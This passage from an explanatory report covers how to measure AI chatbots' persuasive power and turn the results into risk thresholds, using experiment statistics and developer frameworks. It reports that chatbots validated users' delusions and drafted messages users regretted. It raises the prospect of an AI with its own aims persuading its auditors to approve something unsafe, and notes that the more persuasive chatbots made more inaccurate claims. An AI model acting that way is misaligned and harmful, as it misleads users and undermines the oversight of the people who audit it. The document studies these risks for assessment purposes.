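It also measures how easily someone is persuaded in general, not the effect of a particular conversation. Someone might be easy to persuade about planning law but impossible to persuade about immigration. Participants may also get used to the procedure, or carry an argument from one conversation into the next.

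Many participants in the 2026 contest took part several times, but the main analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't estimate how persuadable each person was. Their equation accounts for some participants generally giving higher ratings than others, but has no term for differences in how much persuasion affects them. They did estimate differences between the human persuaders, which were small. Within a typical class of persuaders, such as ordinary people or tournament winners, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

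### Opponents who end up as supporters

In the 2026 contest, 48% of initial opponents switched sides after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. These before–after figures include people who would have switched after a neutral chat.

The human results put a rough upper limit on how many opponents would have switched without persuasion. On average, every group of human persuaders moved people toward the stance. If they didn't reduce the number of converts, that limit is 24%, and the AI produced 24 to 48 extra converts per 100 opponents. The true figure is probably well above 24, because the humans were persuading people too.

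Such a high conversion rate could occur even if the chatbot transformed nobody's views. In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opponents moved about 1.6 times as far as the whole sample. If the same was true in 2026, opponents moved by roughly 22 points on average. If their first ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and each of them moved by exactly 22 points, everyone who started above 28 would cross the midpoint, which is 44% of opponents. Random drift could account for the remaining conversions.

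A uniform shift can therefore explain almost all of the 48%, but a mixture of large and small changes could produce the same figure. Many of the converts may have gone from mild opposition to mild support, which matters in a vote but is a smaller change than "converted" implies.

### People who stopped believing a conspiracy theory

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many psychologists have argued that people hold on to them for emotional reasons and resist contrary evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 meaning "uncertain". The researchers then randomly assigned people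 to a conversation in which the AI either argued against the theory or discussed a neutral topic. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuaded group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers excluded everyone who started below 50, so some of the remaining ratings should have dropped through regression to the mean. This drop was small, because belief in the control group fell by only about 1% of its initial level in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

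After the conversation in the first experiment, 27.4% of the persuaded group rated their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Because so few people fell below the midpoint without persuasion, the limits on the share who did so because of the AI are unusually tight. Ignoring sampling error, that share was between 25% and 27.4% of believers. Costello and colleagues describe these people as having become uncertain. They hadn't necessarily given up the theory, since even a rating of 45 counts as below the midpoint.

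The researchers also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for combinations of characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. The estimated reductions ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points depending on a person's profile, so every profile had an average effect in the intended direction. The median estimate was 9.7 points for people who called the theory extremely important to their beliefs and 9.8 points for people with minimal trust in AI. Because these estimates are averages for similar people, some individuals could still have become more convinced of the theory.

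The effect also lasted much longer than the political effects described earlier. Costello and colleagues found no significant fading after ten days or two months. Even if everybody who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the reduction would still have been 12.7 points. The effect may have lasted because the AI answered the specific evidence each person had given for the belief, leaving them with less reason to return to it.

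The exact percentages need some caution, because the 27.4% and the subgroup estimates come from the original analysis, which has since been corrected. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a summary from the publisher of Science, the researchers found that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and their summary still gives a reduction of about 20%.

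The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the main result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Talking someone out of a conspiracy theory may do them good. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots can also persuade people to adopt such theories. If an experiment found an average effect in that direction, a few participants might have come to believe something that damaged their lives.

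### What it means to find no severe harm

Suppose that 2,000 people talk with a chatbot and none of them suffers a severe harm, such as a delusion that leads them to cut off their family. The true rate could still be well above zero. If the risk per person is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

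*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%*

That is one person in 667, or 1,500 people in a million. Even finding no cases among 77,000 participants would not rule out a rate of about one in 26,000, which would be more than 38,000 people for a product with more than a billion weekly users.

A small average effect does not rule out large changes in a few people. If the chatbot moved 0.15% of people by 80 points, the average would change by 0.12 points, far less than the margin of error in any of the experiments described so far.

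The calculation also assumes that researchers would have noticed a case. An opinion question about tax policy wouldn't reveal a delusion, and a survey that ends right after the conversation would miss anything that developed later. People in a severe crisis may be less likely to join a survey panel. Most persuasion experiments involve one short conversation, while the worst outcomes may come from weeks of heavy use.

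When severe harms appear among chatbot users, a control group is important because the same harms also happen to people who never talk with a chatbot. If 0.1% of people would have a certain crisis in a given month anyway, and heavy chatbot use doubles that risk, an experiment would need about 23,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such an experiment would be expensive, and deliberately exposing people to a suspected severe harm would be unethical, so researchers have to rely partly on records of what users already do.

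### What records of real conversations can show

The largest such analysis, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Clio, a tool that finds patterns in conversations while keeping users' data private.

The researchers were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as a person having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values. Persuasion isn't always disempowering by this definition. Someone who changes their mind because of accurate new facts is better informed. A chatbot may also leave someone worse off without changing their mind, by confirming a delusion they already have.

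Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort somebody's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle.

An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss something this rare. At a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 conversations has a 14% chance of containing no cases. Some of the patterns also couldn't occur in a typical persuasion experiment, because most of these experiments stopped after ten turns or fewer. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its messages with little or no change, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation.

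Sharma and colleagues mostly rated a conversation's potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They also found some evidence of actual harm. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated and acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

A rate of one in 1,000 conversations can also correspond to different shares of people. If a few heavy users account for most of the cases, fewer people are affected, but each is more exposed. If the cases are spread across many users who each have hundreds of conversations a year, the share who experience at least one could be much higher than one in 1,000. The researchers analysed single transcripts, so they couldn't see problems that developed gradually over many conversations.

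Any method for finding rare cases is also sensitive to small error rates. If one conversation in 2,000 is severe, and a method flags all of these but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others, the measured rate will be about one in 1,000, twice the true rate. About half of the flagged conversations will be false alarms.

Cause is the hardest thing to establish from these records. A user who believes that strangers are persecuting him may have come to the chatbot because of that belief. The chatbot may then strengthen the belief or make no difference, and it may talk other users out of similar beliefs. A transcript can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion, which is a fault worth fixing whatever the consequences, but not what the user would have believed without the conversation.

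The same problem affects trends. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They don't attribute the increase to any particular model. This part of the analysis used conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, and the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. Users may also have come to trust AI more and to confide in it about more personal subjects.

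User ratings are also a poor way to detect problems. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential higher than the average conversation, so a company that relied on ratings could miss these cases or even train its models to produce more of them.

A developer could learn much more about cause by randomly assigning users to two versions of the same assistant, one of which flatters and agrees with users less. If severe potential appears in one in 1,000 conversations with the ordinary version and the new version halves that rate, about 47,000 users per version, with one conversation each, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A sample that large is far beyond the budget of most academic experiments, but small for a company with millions of users. Follow-up surveys of both groups could then test whether fewer worrying conversations also meant fewer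 people were harmed.

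## What a risk assessment should take from these numbers

A company with a new model has to decide whether to release it and which uses to forbid. An average effect is good evidence of how the model compares with earlier ones. It can also help the company decide whether the model needs extra safeguards and estimate how much harm it could do, although it is weak evidence for that estimate.

| Task | What the average effect contributes | What else the task needs |
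|---|---|---|
| Tracking capability from one model to the next | Nearly everything, if the test stays the same | An older model in the same experiment |
| Triggering a safeguard at a threshold | The number to compare with the limit | A limit chosen in advance, an upper bound on the effect, and a version of the model tuned to persuade |
| Estimating harm | One term in the calculation | Reach, retention, accuracy, and evidence about rare severe cases |

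### Comparing one model with the next

Averages from randomised experiments suit this task because they are comparable and sensitive to small changes. For example, a direct comparison in the 2025 UK experiments found a 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, which users couldn't tell apart by name.

The comparison breaks down when the issues, participants or instructions change along with the model, as they did between the 2025 and 2026 UK experiments. A developer can avoid this by including an old model every time it tests a new one:

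*gain in capability = new model's effect − old model's effect, in the same experiment*

If the standard deviation is 20 points after adjusting for first ratings, the sample-size formula used earlier shows that detecting a 3-point gain requires about 700 people per model, and detecting a 1-point gain requires about 6,300. An open-weight model, which anybody can download, makes the best reference because companies often retire their own old models, while researchers can run the same copy of an open-weight model years later.

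As models become more persuasive, more participants reach the top of the 0–100 scale and can't move further, so steady improvement may look like a plateau. Reporting the effect on initial opponents as well makes this easier to spot.

### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI once tied persuasion tests to decisions about release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels by comparing a model with human persuaders:

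| Level | The model is about as persuasive as | What could test this |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | A randomised comparison with such an article |
| Medium | Typical human-written content, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | A randomised comparison with ordinary people |
| High | "a country-wide change agent" | Unclear |
| Critical | Something that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Measures of behaviour, and of how many people resist |

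OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

An average effect can show whether a model has reached the medium level. In the 2026 contest, the AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, so it easily reached that level. The high level is much harder to test, because a national political leader's influence comes partly from a huge audience and loyal followers, which a 14-minute chat between strangers doesn't have. The critical level requires moving almost everybody to action, and in the contest about half of the people who initially opposed a stance still didn't support it after talking with the AI. The release decision therefore depended on whether the model was at the medium or high level, and an average effect isn't much help in deciding that.

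In at least one case, OpenAI relied on weaker evidence than a randomised experiment provides. It rated its o1 model a medium risk for political persuasion, and Chen and colleagues criticised the company for relying mainly on how persuasive raters thought a message was. They cite research showing that such ratings rarely correlate with how much a message changes people's minds, so the assessment could have been much too high or much too low. They think Anthropic's evaluations avoided this problem by asking people their opinion before and after reading an argument, although they had other doubts about the design.

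In the 2026 donation experiment, participants' ratings correctly favored the AI over the canvassers but were a poor guide to what the AI had done. Its instructions covered only one of seven fundraising tactics, yet participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

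OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. A tracked risk now has to meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible route to severe harm
- tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm
- the harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- the harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way or at the same scale or cost with existing tools
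- the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria, without specifying which ones they fail. The definition of severity is a likely obstacle, since the harm from a distorted election is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. The evidence on reach also makes it doubtful that a persuasion score closely tracks the potential for harm. But a country can't easily reverse an election result, even if the change of opinion behind it fades within months.

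OpenAI's framework no longer tests models against a persuasion threshold, so a high score doesn't trigger anything under it. OpenAI said it would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate misuse such as influence operations, and continue to study how persuasive its models are.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He agrees that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this doesn't excuse the company. He points to its description of the critical level. A model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest would be dangerous regardless of any laws on labelling AI content.

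This objection is strongest for future models. No experiment described so far comes close to the critical level, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude in 2025 that persuasion didn't belong in the same category as biological weapons. The same evidence is a weaker reason to have no threshold at all, because thresholds are meant to prompt action before a model becomes that capable.

### Google DeepMind and the European code

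In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) says the threshold concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) linked the threshold to expected harm "at severe scale". A result on an ordinary policy question could show that a model changes beliefs substantially, but not that it can do so in a high-stakes setting or cause severe harm.

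Google DeepMind tests for this with human participants. A study it described in March 2026 had a baseline without AI and two AI conditions, "explicit" and "non-explicit" steering (Google DeepMind, 2026). It measured both people's attitudes afterwards and what they did, which is sensible because attitudes and signatures were only weakly related in the petition experiments. The company says it bases its manipulation tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations.

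Google DeepMind still called the threshold exploratory at that point. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but says it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

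Regulation has brought manipulation back onto OpenAI's list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the company's safety practices under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and covers its duties under a Californian law. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three. For manipulation, it calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

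Unlike an experiment, monitoring can find an account that holds thousands of political conversations in the week before a vote, but it can't show whether those conversations changed anyone's mind. It also doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves, because the developer doesn't see the conversations. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models, which a developer can't take back.

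### Why an ordinary model's effect isn't a ceiling

Suppose a developer tests its new model with a simple instruction to be persuasive and finds an effect of 8 points. Someone who wants to win an argument or an election will put more effort into making the model persuasive. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, because a model that declines to persuade would score close to zero until someone found a way around the refusal.

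The 2025 UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how much extra effort can add to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Besides changing the instructions, they tried two kinds of extra training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

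| Change | Effect without it (scale points) | Gain (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, two open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two open-weight models | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Personalising the arguments | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The reward model especially helped one small open-weight model, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9 and making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size on their own computers, so a developer's rules for its best commercial model don't prevent somebody from reaching a similar level of persuasiveness without it.

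The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive options. If you pick the best of many combinations and measure its effect with the same data, the result will be too high, because chance probably helped that combination come out on top. They avoided this by choosing the combinations with one part of the data and measuring them with another. The estimated effect was 15.9 points for everyone and 26.1 for people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 and 15.2 in the average condition.

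Effects could exceed even 15.9 points. The reward model could only select from replies written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect one that selects across different instructions to do better. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier. In the 2026 contest, newer models reached 13.9 points with written instructions alone, although the issues and conversation lengths had also changed.

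Future gains may be smaller. The reward model added little to the leading commercial models, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that psychology limits how persuadable people are. But nobody has established where that limit lies, so a cautious assessment would test an optimised version of each new model.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models in its 2025 framework (Fortune, 2025). The 2023 version had promised to test versions tailored to each kind of misuse. Under the 2025 version, whether to test fine-tuned models depends on the access people will have, for example if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights.

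The data needed for this kind of training are also sensitive. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts from the 2026 contest. Many contain personal data, and anyone who had the transcripts and a record of how much each one changed a participant's view could use them to train a more persuasive model.

### Showing that an effect is below a limit

A developer might promise extra safeguards for any model with an average effect of 5 points or more, then test a model on a small group and report "no significant effect". That result may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect of that size.

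The right test uses the upper end of the margin of error:

*upper bound = estimated effect + 1.645 × standard error*

If the true effect were as high as the limit, the upper bound would fall below the limit only 5% of the time. The developer can therefore say that the model is under the limit when the upper bound is below it. The table shows three hypothetical studies, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points.

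| People per group | Estimated effect | Standard error | Significantly above zero? | Upper bound | Shown to be below 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.0 | 2.5 | No | 7.1 | No |
| 3,200 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Yes | 3.8 | Yes |
| 3,200 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 5.3 | No |

The first two studies have the same estimate, but only the study with the significant effect supports clearing the model. Judging by significance would lead to the opposite conclusion and would reward companies for running small studies.

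The same mistake is easy to make with published results. In the September 2026 follow-up, the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, but its confidence interval went up to 1.9 points, the same as the estimate for the AI. The humans' effect may have disappeared or been as large as the AI's estimated effect.

To have an 80% chance of showing that a model is below a limit, a developer needs roughly this many people:

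*people per group ≈ 12.4 × (standard deviation ÷ (limit − true effect))²*

If the limit is 5 and the true effect is 3, the test requires about 1,240 people per group. If the true effect is 4, it requires nearly 5,000. (The multiplier is 12.4 instead of the earlier 15.7 because the test is one-sided.) A developer that tests several sets of instructions should require every set to pass.

The limit can also be the performance of human persuaders, as in OpenAI's 2023 levels. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the gap between the AI and the humans. In the 2026 result, the AI clearly exceeded the limit set by professional canvassers typing in a chat window, since its lead was at least 4.3 points even at the low end of the confidence interval.

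When a study doesn't show whether a model is above or below a limit, the developer needs a default. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. For example, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. A developer could treat persuasion the same way once it has chosen a limit.

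An upper bound accounts only for sampling error, not for better instructions, extra training or a more persuadable audience. Developers should therefore calculate it for an optimised version of the model and for the people they are most worried about.

### Informing people and manipulating them

A risk threshold based on average effects counts every change of mind as a danger. A chatbot that moves people 10 points with accurate facts about a tax would get the same score as one that moves them 10 points with invented figures.

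In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that the UK and American results are good news. Facts and evidence worked better than psychological techniques, so he thinks chatbots persuade the way people do, by making arguments. He also thinks we should want people to respond to evidence. He compares chatbots to books, which can also be full of lies and which we have learned to live with.

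The evidence on accuracy complicates this. In the 2025 UK experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect (scale points) | Change in share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
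|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of open-weight models | +0.3 (could be zero) | +4.9 |
| Most persuasive combinations, compared with the average condition | +6.5 | −14.0 |

In the most persuasive combinations, the chatbots made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or about seven, were inaccurate. The average condition had roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation.

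Inaccurate claims may not make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the standard instructions to use facts. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models probably make inaccurate claims because they run out of good facts when trying to produce as many as possible. Stafford says this sounds like the formal definition of bullshit, in which the speaker cares how a claim sounds and not whether it is true.

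People may stop trusting models that prove unreliable, as he expects, but the 2026 contest suggests that they won't notice the inaccuracies during the conversation and would have to find out later, from the news or a friend. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

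In 2026, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A regulator who looked only at persuasive effects would miss this difference, even though developers can probably improve a model's accuracy more easily than they can make people harder to persuade.

Researchers could measure how much of an effect depends on false claims by correcting them afterwards and asking for people's opinions again. If a hypothetical chatbot moves people by 10 points, and 7 points remain after the corrections, about 3 points depended on the false claims. (The corrections may also make people doubt claims that were true, so this would probably be an overestimate.)

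A chatbot can manipulate people without saying anything false. It can leave out everything on the other side, or hide the fact that someone is paying for it to persuade. A fact-check won't find either problem, so an assessment should record what the chatbot omitted and what it told people about its purpose, as well as whether its claims were true.

### From capability to harm

Estimates of harm need the reach and retention figures discussed earlier, which can completely change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues' chatbots moved opinions by 5 to 12 points, but the team concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably didn't pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because it is hard to get voters to talk with one. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

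Some harms require persuading only a few people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with aims of its own could influence the people whose job is to audit it. A model that persuaded three auditors to approve something unsafe could do a lot of damage without affecting public opinion. The average effect on participants discussing UK policy is poor evidence of how easily auditors could be persuaded. Auditors have expertise and know to be suspicious, which may make them harder to persuade, but they may also spend months working with the system, which may make them easier to persuade.

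The average effect also doesn't measure how AI persuasion changes who has power. Wealthy campaigns gain an advantage if only they can afford the best persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign uses the same model, power may shift to the company that supplies it, because the company can decide which positions the model will argue for. Cheap persuasion could instead help small charities compete with established rivals. The outcome depends on prices and access rules, so a risk assessment has to examine those directly.

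### A worked record for one model

In a hypothetical example, a developer decides in advance that a new model needs extra safeguards unless the upper bound on the persuasive effect of its optimised version is below 12 points. The developer then randomly assigns 2,600 people to each of four groups: the new model with ordinary instructions, the new model optimised to persuade, last year's model optimised in the same way, and a neutral chat. The standard deviation is 20 points.

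| Item | Result | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, ordinary instructions | 7.0 points; upper bound 7.9 | None on its own, because users can write better instructions |
| Effect, optimised version | 11.2 points; upper bound 12.1 | Whether to apply the extra safeguards |
| Comparator: last year's model, optimised | 9.8 points, so the gain is 1.4 (0.3 to 2.5) | How soon to test again |
| Retention | 40% after a month, or about 4.5 points | How long before an election to step up monitoring |
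| Reach | One account could hold 50,000 conversations before anyone noticed | How many political conversations to allow before a human reviews the account |
| Rare harms | No severe cases among 5,200 people; the rate could still be 1 in 1,700 | Whether to release the model gradually and follow up reports of harm |
| Accuracy | 14% of claims inaccurate with ordinary instructions, 27% when optimised | Whether to retrain the model before release |

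The estimate for the optimised version is below the limit but its upper bound is not, so the developer applies the safeguards. It forbids campaign use and prevents customers from fine-tuning the model on records of which conversations changed people's minds.

A risk assessment can use the reach figure to estimate how much account reviews would reduce a campaign's effect. With the 10% conversion, 50% field discount and 40% retention from the earlier campaign example, an unnoticed account gains 1,000 supporters. A review that stopped the account after 5,000 conversations would cut that to 100.

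The developer may think the safeguards are unnecessary and want to run a larger study. If the true effect is 11.2 points, a study with about 7,700 people per group would have an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the limit. The developer should choose the sample size beforehand and publish the result whatever it is. If the true effect were exactly at the 12-point limit, each new study would have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, and a developer that ran five studies and reported only the most favorable result would have a 23% chance of doing so.
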